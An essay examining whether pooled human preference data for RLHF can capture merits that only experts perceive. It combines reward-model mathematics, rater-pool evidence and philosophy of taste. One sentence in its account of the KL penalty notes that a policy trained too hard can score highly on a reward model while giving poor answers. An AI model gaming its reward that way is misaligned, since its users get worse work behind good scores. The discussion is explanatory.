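# Can pooled human preference data capture values that only experts can perceive?

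## How preference data is used to train AI, and what the question asks

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good paragraph, while almost anyone can read two paragraphs and say which they prefer. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was used to train ChatGPT and later chat assistants. Many of these judges have no special training in what they judge, and some merits seem to be visible only to people with such training. It is unclear how well preference learning can capture those merits.

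Suppose a language model has produced two English translations of a short poem. Translation A rhymes, scans and reads easily. Translation B is a little awkward at first, but it keeps a double meaning that is central to the original and that A loses. Ninety-five ordinary fluent readers of English and five people who have translated poetry for years compare the two. Of the ordinary readers, 57 prefer A and 38 prefer B. All five translators prefer B, although translators are seldom unanimous in practice. The total is 57 to 43 for A.

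### How comparisons become a trained model

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a pipeline that starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect comparisons of its outputs, fit a scoring model to those comparisons, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well.

To collect preference comparisons, a company has a language model answer the same prompt twice and asks a rater to mark the better answer. Some companies also ask how much better it is. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, with no tie. Before training, developers commonly discard these degrees and keep only the winner. Meta's Llama 2 team did use the strength of each preference in training, but the Llama 3 team dropped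 it after seeing diminishing gains. When only the winner is kept, the judgment of a translator who thinks answer A badly distorts a poem counts the same as that of a casual reader who slightly prefers A.

Companies often buy this labour from vendors. Buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the comparisons then arrive in weekly batches. A contract of about half a million dollars counts as small. The case for paying for comparisons, as Lambert puts it, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plainly true of much everyday writing. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert sets two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Anyone can answer, but it is less certain what the answer records, because a reader with no view about double meanings will still click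 on A or B. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often respond without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question.

The developers next fit a reward model, a model that gives any output a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a text into one number. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

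$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. In the poem case, 57 of 100 raters chose A, so the best-fitting gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln(57/43)$, or about 0.28, because $\sigma(0.28)$ is about 0.57. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5.28 and 5 fit exactly as well as 0.28 and 0.

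Training finds that gap by minimizing a penalty, which for each comparison is $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The penalty is small when the reward model scores the rater's choice well above the alternative and large when it scores it well below. If the model gives A and B equal scores, the average penalty over the hundred votes is 0.693. At a gap of 0.28, the average falls to its minimum, 0.683. At a gap of 2, which would give A an 88% chance of winning, the 43 votes for B raise the average to 0.987.

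A hundred votes on one pair is a simplification. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 100,000 prompts with paired answers, and a single network has to fit them all. Developers usually train on the data only once, so that the network learns general features that winning answers tend to share instead of memorising pairs. It can then use those features to score a translation that no rater has seen.

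The underlying mathematics assumes a single judge. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model feedback as coming from one human whose desires follow some reward function, plus random noise, and note that practice departs from this model in several ways. One departure is that real datasets contain many people's judgments. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models trained on "aggregate pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers". Pooling means fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons without regard to who made them. Because the formula has no term for who voted, the five translators add five votes to B's total, and the data can't distinguish their reasoned choice from an accidental one.

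What remains is to train the policy, which is the language model in its role as the producer of outputs. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the InstructGPT recipe this runs over another 100,000 or so prompts. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r\,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

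The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s answers. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained too hard to maximise its scores can score highly while giving poor answers. In the poem example, training favours translations like A, if only slightly.

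Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) places DPO in the same line of work as the reward models it replaces, and DPO uses the same votes.

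Developers no longer rely only on comparisons at this stage of training. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, they reward correct answers directly. No program can check whether a double meaning came through, so for the poem they still depend on a person's judgement or a model of it.

### Who makes the comparisons

OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Casper and colleagues note that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the data was gathered, though he says that "professional workforces" now generate the datasets for the most popular models.

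The business press fills in some of the rest, mostly describing a move towards paid specialists. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) covers Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI companies. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Mercor was working with tens of thousands of experts in fields from medicine and law to comedy and wine. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Outsource Accelerator, a trade outlet, reports that Mercor seeks dermatologists at $250 an hour and poets, whose work is close to that of the five translators, at $150.

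Generalists nevertheless seem to do most of the work. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, cites pay figures that Mercor compiled: $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks, $75 to $200 for licensed professionals, and an average of $31 across the industry. An average so close to the bottom tier suggests that specialists work a small share of the total hours. In early findings from ADM+S, an Australian research centre that interviewed ten data workers, most did general tasks and described specialised, well-paid ones as rare. Ten interviews are too few to estimate the proportion of generalists, but they are consistent with the pay figures.

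Much of the specialists' work also involves tasks other than comparing answers. Alice Chiao, the emergency physician in Gold's story, grades answers against a rubric that she and other doctors wrote, and rewrites those she finds misleading or alarmist. The experts in the Dagens PS report write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the result. A company could therefore employ thousands of doctors and still get most of the comparisons for its general reward model from lay raters. Outsiders do not know what share of the comparisons comes from each group.

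AI models also act as raters. Lambert says that human data was the only workable source of feedback until models improved, and that nobody outside the companies knows the current balance between human and AI labels. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* describes a system that sends some comparisons to people and others to language models, because human annotators are expensive and make mistakes on material beyond their expertise. Manning, which publishes Lambert's book, says in its summary of the book that AI labels cost a fraction of what human labels do, and describes human data as noisy but low in bias. That may be true for tastes that most people share. Noise averages out as raters are added, but if most readers cannot detect the double meaning, their shared blindness is a bias that another thousand such readers would not remove.

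### What it would mean to capture an expert's value

B's double meaning is an example of an expertise-dependent value, which is a merit or fault that people reliably perceive only after training or practice in a field. The definition includes "reliably" because some of the 38 lay readers who chose B may have liked its plainness or guessed, while the translators would pick out the same kind of merit in the next poem. A lay rater can lack a fact about the original, a trained ear, or years of experience in the practice. Expertise also depends on the task, so Chiao is an expert rater of advice about a child's fever and, as far as anyone knows, a lay rater of translated verse. The definition covers only perception and leaves open whether a reader who would rather have the rhymes ought to get them.

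To "capture" such a value can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

In the most modest sense, a reward model captures expert values if it can predict experts' choices, such as which of two translations they would pick. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested this by fitting Bradley–Terry reward models to scientists' own judgements of novelty, feasibility and probability. On pairs held back from training, the biology model agreed with the scientists 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability, where guessing would give 50%. The best general-purpose reward model tested scored 49%, 53% and 55%. The fitted models also predicted the scientists' choices better than the level of agreement among humans would suggest. So a Bradley–Terry model can learn at least part of an expert judgement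 when experts supply the comparisons. The gap between the specialised and general models is weaker evidence about expertise itself, because the specialised models had also been trained on this particular task.

Similar tests exist for translation, though they use ordinary text rather than verse. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a small three-year-old model built only to judge translations, on a benchmark where a model must pick which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. On the hard English-to-Chinese pairs, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. From Chinese into English, it was right 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o. A model can evidently predict human ratings well in one direction and poorly in the other, even within a single pair of languages.

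A stronger sense is representation, which means that the reward model tracks the distinction the experts draw. A model could agree with the translators on nine pairs out of ten without tracking that distinction. Suppose the faithful translations in its data also happen to be the unrhymed ones. A preference for unrhymed lines would then give the right answer nearly every time, and the double meaning would not affect the score. Researchers can test for this with pairs that separate the two features, such as a rhymed version that keeps the double meaning and an unrhymed one that loses it.

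A reader of the finished poem cares most about the production sense, in which training leads the policy to write translations that practised translators would admire. Ranking two existing drafts correctly does not guarantee this, since training can push the policy towards texts unlike either draft. An admirable translation also does not prove that the preference data had any effect, because the policy may have learned the skill from its original training text, which probably contained a great many good translations. A fair test would show the same translators the policy's work from before and after preference training, without telling them which was which.

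In each of these senses, the outcome depends on whom the company asks and how it combines their answers. If a hundred practised translators had compared A and B, B would presumably have won under the same formula. B would also have won, by 58 to 57, if the company had kept its original hundred raters but counted each translator's vote four times. To weight votes this way, the company would need a record of which raters are translators, information that pooling ignores, and some reason to trust them.

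Real data can be about as sensitive as this toy example. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They filtered for consistency, not expertise, but the change shows that who is in the pool can decide the result. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for "whose preferences are included and how they're weighed".

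## How a value can be visible only to some people

A company that counts each translator's vote four times is assuming that translators see something in B that most readers miss. Philosophers have long argued over whether some people can see value that others can't, and those who think so disagree about what the others lack. If lay readers lack only a piece of information, the company could print it above the poems, but it couldn't give them ten years of translating experience that way.

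### Judges who perceive more

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), treats beauty as a feeling in the person who reads or looks, but he thinks some people's feelings are better guides than others'. Feelings can't be false because they don't describe the world, which would seem to make every reader's taste equally good. Yet nobody, he says, takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He resolves this conflict by arguing that certain qualities in objects are naturally fitted to please or displease people, and that many people are in no condition to respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes this as a subjectivism that does not lead to relativism.

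Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain the difference. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both say it is good, but one complains of a slight taste of leather and the other of a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, though it would have been harder to convince the people who laughed.

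Hume calls this ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture "delicacy", and it is the first of his five marks of a true judge. The judge also needs practice in the particular art, and must have compared many works of differing quality, because someone who has seen only coarse paintings will admire them without reserve. Freedom from prejudice lets the judge adopt the standpoint of the author's intended audience. Good sense lets the judge see how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose. Few people have all five marks, and Hume takes the joint verdict of those who do as the standard of taste.

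Hume's remarks on practice apply to paid raters. He says a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" that hides how the parts relate, and that a florid, superficial kind of beauty pleases at first but soon palls. A rater who reads two translations once and clicks has had only that first reading. If Hume is right, some of the 57 votes for A record a liking for the rhymes that would fade by the third reading. A company could check this cheaply by asking the same readers again after they had had a week to reread both poems.

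Hume accepts that people can disagree without either having a defect. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thinks no standard could settle which preference is right. Some of the people who want the rhymes may just have a different temperament from the translators.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill describes something close to a preference comparison in which only qualified people vote. He holds that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill sees no other way to settle such questions, or to tell which of two pains is worse. He therefore holds that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, even if the fool disagrees, because the fool knows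 only one side of the question.

Mill wants judges who are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both options. All 95 lay readers of the poem have read both translations, but any who never caught the double meaning have not had the experience that B offers, so they don't qualify. On his test the result would be five votes to none for B, plus the votes of any lay readers who did catch it.

Mill knows that people familiar with the higher pleasures often choose the lower ones. He attributes some of these choices to weakness of will. In other cases, he says, the person has already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which is "a very tender plant" and dies when work and company leave no room for it. This is psychologically believable, but it protects his test from counterevidence. If everyone who switches to the lower pleasure thereby stops being a competent judge, no vote could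 ever go against the higher one. People who stay with the higher pleasure may also be unable to judge both. Hume says that inferior work pains someone used to the best, while other people go on enjoying it. A translator who has read a thousand rhymed versions may no longer be able to enjoy a good rhyme, and so would not know both pleasures either.

### Values learned by taking part

The people who laughed at Sancho's kinsmen already wanted good wine, but a person may not yet want the thing on offer. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants candy. The child gets 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has no reason not to cheat. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find new reasons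 in the game itself, in its particular kind of analysis, imagination and competition. Cheating would then deprive the child of what he or she now plays for.

Chess in this story is what MacIntyre calls a practice, a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence. People achieve certain goods by trying to meet those standards, and in the process they extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Farming and architecture count as practices, but planting turnips and laying bricks do not. Candy is a good external to chess, because the child could get it in other ways. The internal goods are available only through chess or games like it, and MacIntyre holds that people can recognise them only by taking part and that anyone without that experience is not competent to judge them. *Exclusion and Legitimacy* (Kazakov, 2021) counts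 a practice's history among its critical components, along with internal goods and standards of excellence. The history matters because newcomers inherit standards from earlier players and have to let those standards correct their own preferences, whereas preference learning takes the rater's existing preferences as the standard.

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why no one can work out the value of such goods in advance. Some experiences, such as tasting a durian for the first time, teach a person what something is like when nothing else could. Others change what the person cares about, and having a child often does both. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires all say they love it and that no human could understand. Their reports are poor evidence about whether to accept, because becoming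 a vampire may have created the preference they are reporting.

This is a difficulty for Mill, who treats the verdict of people who have tried both pleasures as a discovery about those pleasures. But if long practice also reshapes what people want, their agreement may partly reflect that change. Paul's argument does not show that the later preferences are worse, or that people should avoid acquiring them. Nearly everything an adult values came from such a change. In preference data, a layperson's comparison therefore records what that person values now, and there may be no settled fact about what they would value after ten years of translating poetry.

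C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, gives an example from rock climbing. Outsiders tend to think the sport is about strength or danger, and he needed long experience to see the value of graceful movement and fine balance. Outsiders also misjudge difficulty. They are impressed by steep overhangs and big leaps, many of which any decent climber can manage, while some of the hardest climbs are less steep and demand small, delicate movements. If that's right, lay viewers comparing videos of two climbs would often agree that the easier one was harder.

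Nguyen also describes "intimate reasons," which only members of some community can fully grasp. Outsiders may not understand such a reason at all, because it depends on the community's own language, or they may understand the words without feeling the reason's force. He suggests that perhaps only people who have lived through trauma can directly grasp why it matters to protect others from reminders of their own trauma. Another of his examples is a critic who praises the "jagged, abrupt textures" in Thelonious Monk's piano playing. The remark will move a listener who already knows what such textures can do, but it may put other people off. An outsider can still give weight to an intimate reason by trusting an insider's word. The gap also need not be permanent, since some groups have not had the chance to put their experience into words that have reached everyone else.

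An expert may have authority over only some of the values involved in a task. Nguyen points out that doctors know how a treatment will affect someone's health but are not the authority on what the patient wants from life, and that people who build machine-learning systems have no special insight into fairness. A company that hires doctors to compare clinical replies could mistakenly treat their preferences about how much risk to accept as medical knowledge.

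### Knowing without a rule

John McDowell's essay *Virtue and Reason* (1979) gives a reason to doubt that experts who perceive a value can always write down what they look for in a list that lay raters could use. He says a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and because it is reliable, what it reveals counts as knowledge. He calls it "a sort of perceptual capacity". The person need not think of the behaviour as kind. *Perception as Input and as Reason for Action* (2020) summarises his view as the claim that a virtuous person perceives the right thing to do as well as the facts of the situation.

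McDowell denies that anyone could turn this capacity into rules. However carefully the rules were written, applying them mechanically would sometimes be plainly wrong, and a kind person would see this without having a better rule ready. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a set of teaching notes on the essay, describes hard cases in which two people argue over what to do until one runs out of reasons and complains, "You just don't see it." If all moral judgement were deduction from principles, the complaint would only show that someone was not clever enough to finish the deduction. McDowell thinks it can correctly describe what has gone wrong.

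The same may hold outside ethics. In Nguyen's example, a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention by combining cues such as skin tone, movement and eye contact. Nguyen follows the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in holding that simple explicit rules are mainly for beginners, who leave them behind as they gain experience. A tacit criterion is a standard that an expert applies reliably but cannot fully put into words. Nguyen's argument requires only that some expertise is tacit, which is much easier to accept than Dreyfus's view that experts hardly use rules at all.

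Hume is more hopeful about explanation. He thinks a good critic can silence a bad one by stating a principle of art, showing that it holds in works the bad critic already admires, and applying it to the disputed work. He compares producing the principle to finding the key in the cask. McDowell would expect some cases to have no such principle. The poem's translators can surely state part of a rule about when a double meaning is worth giving up a rhyme for, but I doubt anybody could state all of it.

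Comparisons seem well suited to tacit criteria, because a translator can prefer one translation to another without stating a rule. A reward model fitted to such choices isn't a rule in McDowell's sense either, since nobody could read it off and apply it by hand. His argument doesn't show that a reward model must fail, but it does give a reason to be careful about new cases. He draws on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds two correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing he is continuing in the same way. No finite set of examples rules out every such continuation. People mostly avoid them because they share a sense of what is similar to what, and it is an open question how far a network trained on text shares that sense.

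### Three kinds of expertise-dependent value

These accounts describe different things that a lay rater might lack, and the difference affects what the rater's comparisons can show.

A fact-dependent value is one that a lay person would recognise if told the relevant facts. Suppose a parent compares two answers about a child's fever and prefers the one with the warmer tone, which recommends a dose above the safe limit. The parent cares more about the child's safety than about tone, and would change their preference after learning the limit. They could then also check the next answer against it.

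A discernment-dependent value is one that a lay person cares about but cannot detect without trained perception. Parents shown videos of two babies would care a great deal about which one was ill, but most would miss what Nguyen's paediatrician sees. Telling them to look at skin tone and eye contact would help a little, but they still couldn't tell which skin tone was worrying. Hume's wine drinkers were in the same position. Such raters tend to judge by a proxy feature, a visible property such as length or polish, instead of the merit they cannot see. Their votes will be uninformative about the merit if the proxy feature is unrelated to it, and less accurate than random guesses if better work tends to look less impressive, as with the climbs.

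A practice-dependent value is one that a person can understand and care about only by taking part in a practice. MacIntyre's example is the internal goods of chess. A lay rater may notice the difference between two games, hear an explanation of why one is finer, and still prefer the one with more captures. Lay raters with this preference could agree closely with one another and give the same answers a month later, so a company that removed inconsistent raters would keep them.

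A small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula shows why votes alone cannot reveal which kind of value is involved. Let $m$ be B's advantage over A in the expertise-dependent merit. Let $d$ be the share of that advantage a reader perceives, from 0 to 1, and $v$ how much the reader cares about it. Let $s$ be the pull of everything else, such as rhyme and ease, with a negative $s$ favouring A. Then

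$$P(\text{reader picks } B) = \sigma(v\,d\,m + s)$$

Of the 95 lay readers, 38 (40%) chose B. If we treat the readers as alike, the sum inside the brackets is $\ln(38/57)$, or about −0.41. Because the votes determine only this sum, they are equally consistent with readers who would care about the double meaning but can't detect it ($d = 0$) and readers who detect it perfectly but don't care about it ($v = 0$).

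An experiment could separate these cases. Suppose the company shows the same readers a short note explaining the double meaning, and 40 of the 57 who chose A now switch. B then has 78 of the 95 votes, and the sum rises by about 1.93 to $\ln(78/17)$, or about 1.52. This suggests that many of these readers would have cared about the double meaning from the start if they had known about it. If the value is discernment-dependent, a note that gives the experts' verdict may change the votes on this poem, but the readers will be no better at judging the next one without help. If it is practice-dependent, most readers will understand the note and still prefer the rhymes.

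Real values will often mix the three kinds. A reader who doesn't know the original language doesn't know that the line has two meanings. Once told, the same reader may still be unable to hear whether B conveys both meanings naturally or awkwardly. Seeing why a translator would give up a rhyme for this may take some experience of translating. The three kinds describe what a particular person lacks at a particular time. Nguyen's point about communities that have not yet found a public language suggests that a value could move from practice-dependent to an easier kind as explanations improve.

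### Whether the judges can be chosen fairly

All of this assumes that somebody can identify the good judges. A long-standing objection to Hume is that he cannot do this without circular reasoning. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's statement of the problem: good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. A company risks the same circularity if it hires poetry raters because they prefer the right poems, then uses their preferences to determine which poems are right.

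Windsor argues that most of Hume's marks of a good critic are easy to check. Good sense and freedom from prejudice show up outside art, and anyone can find out how many works a critic has studied and compared. Delicacy is harder to check. The key in the cask proved that the kinsmen had detected iron and leather, but not that a hint of iron makes wine worse. To show that a critic detects what matters, Hume needs some independent way to know what matters.

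On Windsor's reading, Hume uses the test of time to identify true judges. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris and London, and we can know this without knowing who the true judges are. People can draw general rules from works that last, then use those rules to check a critic. Windsor imagines two visitors arguing about Caravaggio in the National Gallery. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's far hand is too large for its distance. The other hadn't noticed, but accepts that such errors count against a painting of that period. If this happens repeatedly over the afternoon, the second visitor has good reason to think that the first has the more delicate taste. The argument isn't circular, because the rules come from lasting works rather than from the judges they are used to identify.

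Windsor also rejects an easier defence from the philosopher Jeffrey Wieand, that the circle would at most stop people from identifying true judges, who might still exist. Windsor replies that this would make the standard practically useless and leave no reason to believe in it. It would be useless to a company deciding whom to hire, for example, because the company couldn't identify the true judges.

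I think his own answer meets the charge of bad logic, but it leaves a practical doubt about how independent the test of time is. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and returned to favour only in the early twentieth, and as Windsor notes, people usually credit the revival to a critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor responds that it doesn't matter who starts the acclaim so long as it becomes general and lasting. But critics, teachers and curators also influence which works stay in print and on museum walls, and the public can't keep admiring works it never sees. Lasting admiration is therefore some evidence of merit, but weaker evidence where the experts being tested also control which works survive.

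The test is also slow, and a chat reply written last week has had no time to earn a lasting reputation. A company would have to test its raters on old work with a settled reputation and assume that the skill carries over to new work. That assumption seems reasonable for translations of poems and riskier for kinds of text that did not exist until recently.

Windsor finds a deeper weakness in the claim that all people share the same underlying principles of taste. Hume's examples of lasting greatness come from a narrow Western tradition, and different arts may call for different judges. Windsor suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated in a state that impairs good sense. He proposes replacing the single standard with many "worlds" of shared feeling, each with its own good judges. This makes the theory more believable but narrows what it can support. The five translators would have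 authority within the world of translated poetry, but a reader outside it who wanted a poem that rhymes could fairly ask why their verdict should matter.

### Discernment or snobbery

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a less flattering explanation of expert taste. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of French people from the 1960s to argue that preferences in music, pictures and food follow education and social origin. On his account, people absorb the tastes of their class at home and at school, and experience them as natural good judgement. Liking the right things marks a person as belonging, and disdain for popular taste keeps others out. The translators' preference for an awkward, unrhymed poem might be a marker of belonging too.

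Hume's essay gives some support to the suspicion of elitism. He assumes that coarse paintings would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and that only someone used to finer things would find fault with vulgar ballads. Nguyen, who defends experts at length, concedes that outsiders can't tell sincere judgements of artistic quality from "old-boy-network elitism masquerading behind a facade of expertise". He denies that his own view is elitist because nobody masters more than a small part of human knowledge. A nuclear scientist, for example, is probably a lay person in carpentry, and a carpenter's ability to judge a joint is also expertise.

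Bourdieu's surveys can't settle the matter, because we should expect taste to follow class even if experts perceive something real. Discernment takes practice, which requires time and often money, and Mill says that people lose their intellectual tastes when they have no time or opportunity to indulge them. If well-off people get more practice, they will be more discerning. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to change a work's status without changing the work itself.

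A company could hide from the translators who wrote A and B, or tell some of them that a famous poet wrote A and others that a chatbot did. If their choices followed the label, they would be responding to prestige. A scholar of the original language could also list the double meanings in twenty poems before anybody translated them. The translators, without seeing the list, could then say which versions preserved something and where. Translators who shared only a snobbish preference for plain verse would have trouble finding the right lines. The company could also compare translators from very different backgrounds, since a class habit should be weaker among people who learned the craft without the upbringing.

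Some of the 40 lay readers who switched after reading the note may have deferred to it without seeing the double meaning themselves. The company should also test this by giving other readers a note describing a double meaning that isn't there. If just as many of them switched, the first result would show deference rather than recognition.

Choosing a good test of expertise can take expertise. Nguyen discusses the popular claim that wine expertise is a sham because experts can't tell red wine from white. He says press reports got the experiment behind this claim wrong, because the tasters were undergraduates studying wine science, not professionals. He also thinks the test is a bad one, because some reds are light and crisp and some whites are rich and heavy, so taste alone doesn't always separate them. Both points seem fair, but a group of pretenders could make similar objections to any test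 they failed. The best protection is for experts and sceptics to agree on the test, and on what would count as failing it, before the tasting.

Such tests work best when there is independent evidence to check a judgment against, as there was at the bottom of the cask. Nguyen says that some fields have a litmus test, a success that outsiders can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up. He calls fields without one "cognitive islands", and gives ethics and art as the clearest examples. In these fields, blind trials can still show that experts perceive the same feature and aren't just following one another's reputations. But the trials can't show that the feature is worth caring about, because the only people who can judge that have already learned to care about it. Real discernment can also serve as a status symbol, since the translators may hear exactly what they claim to hear in B and also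 enjoy being the sort of people who hear it.

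## What lay raters and expert raters record when they compare the same things

The 95 readers and five translators of the poem are invented, but researchers have often asked real lay and expert raters to judge the same texts. Their judgments usually differ to some degree. How much this matters for preference learning depends on what the lay raters were responding to.

### Voting without seeing the merit

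A reader who can't tell which translation keeps the double meaning may choose at random with respect to it, either by clicking carelessly or by judging carefully on something unrelated, such as line length. The reader may instead follow a proxy feature that tends to accompany the merit. If translators who preserve double meanings also tend to punctuate well, a reader who likes tidy punctuation will often pick the faithful version without knowing why it is better. The reader may also follow a proxy feature that runs against the merit. If faithful translations tend to be awkward, a reader who prefers easy reading will often pick the less faithful version.

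Suppose a reader picks the easier of two translations 90% of the time and can't perceive faithfulness at all. If the easier translation is also the more faithful one in half of all pairs, the reader picks the more faithful one 50% of the time. If the easier translation is more faithful in 80% of pairs, that figure rises to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and if it is more faithful in only 30% of pairs, the figure falls to 34%. Only the translations differ between these cases, so a company that got reliable choices from this reader on last year's outputs could get unreliable ones on this year's.

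Agreement among raters is a poor guide to what they are doing. Careless clickers will agree with one another about as often as chance predicts, but readers who all follow ease of reading will agree strongly whether or not ease tracks the merit. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that discounts luck. One of the most common, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out along with its rivals, is Cohen's kappa:

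$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who agree on 70% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4. To learn whether lay raters detect a merit, researchers need to compare their judgments with something outside the lay pool, generally expert judgments.

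### Two pools judging the same chatbot answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares lay and expert ratings in MultiPref, a dataset from the Ai2 project that produced *Hybrid Preferences*. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two people screened as domain experts judged each pair on a five-point scale.

Each pool had only two raters, so it often had no majority. The two experts disagreed on about half of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Expert and crowd labels differed on 23.6% of these. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and on another 14.4% one pool chose a winner while the other called a tie.

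That 9.2% is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the full dataset. Jha regards it as a lower bound because comparisons on which each pool agrees internally are probably easier. The true rate may well be higher, but it depends on the rule for settling split pools. Under the rules Jha tried, reversals make up between 2.5% and 29.8% of the full dataset.

The crowd workers' label matched the experts' on 76.4% of the unanimous comparisons, which is more than two unrelated sets of votes would be likely to produce, so they were evidently not choosing at random. Either they saw much of what the experts saw, or they followed features that usually accompany it. In the reversals, both crowd workers preferred an answer that both experts rejected, which looks more like the effect of a feature that runs against what the experts valued. But Jha did not test what caused the gap, and a difference in priorities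 would produce the same votes.

Some of the gap between experts and crowd workers in MultiPref may be what any two groups of people would produce. In MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts rated some of the same answers. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5%, including 8.5% where they chose opposite winners. Neither group consisted of lay raters, yet they chose opposite winners almost as often as the experts and crowd workers in MultiPref did. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the tasks and models were different.

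In both datasets, the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used expert or crowd labels, because reversals in one direction largely cancelled reversals in the other. Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Switching pools typically moved a MultiPref model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most neighbouring models were further apart than that. When Jha repeatedly resampled the comparisons and recomputed both rankings, at least one model changed places in 28% of the resamples. The estimated chance of such a change rises to 86% for ten models spread evenly over the same range, and to nearly 100% for twenty. These estimates assume that the models' shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only six models.

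A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it still trains on reversals that cancel out in a ranking. Jha expects reward models to inherit the difference between the pools but did not train one. Jha instead tested three AI judges, which are language models prompted to say which answer is better. All three, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The judge with the largest gap agreed with the crowd 53.8% of the time and with the experts 46.9%.

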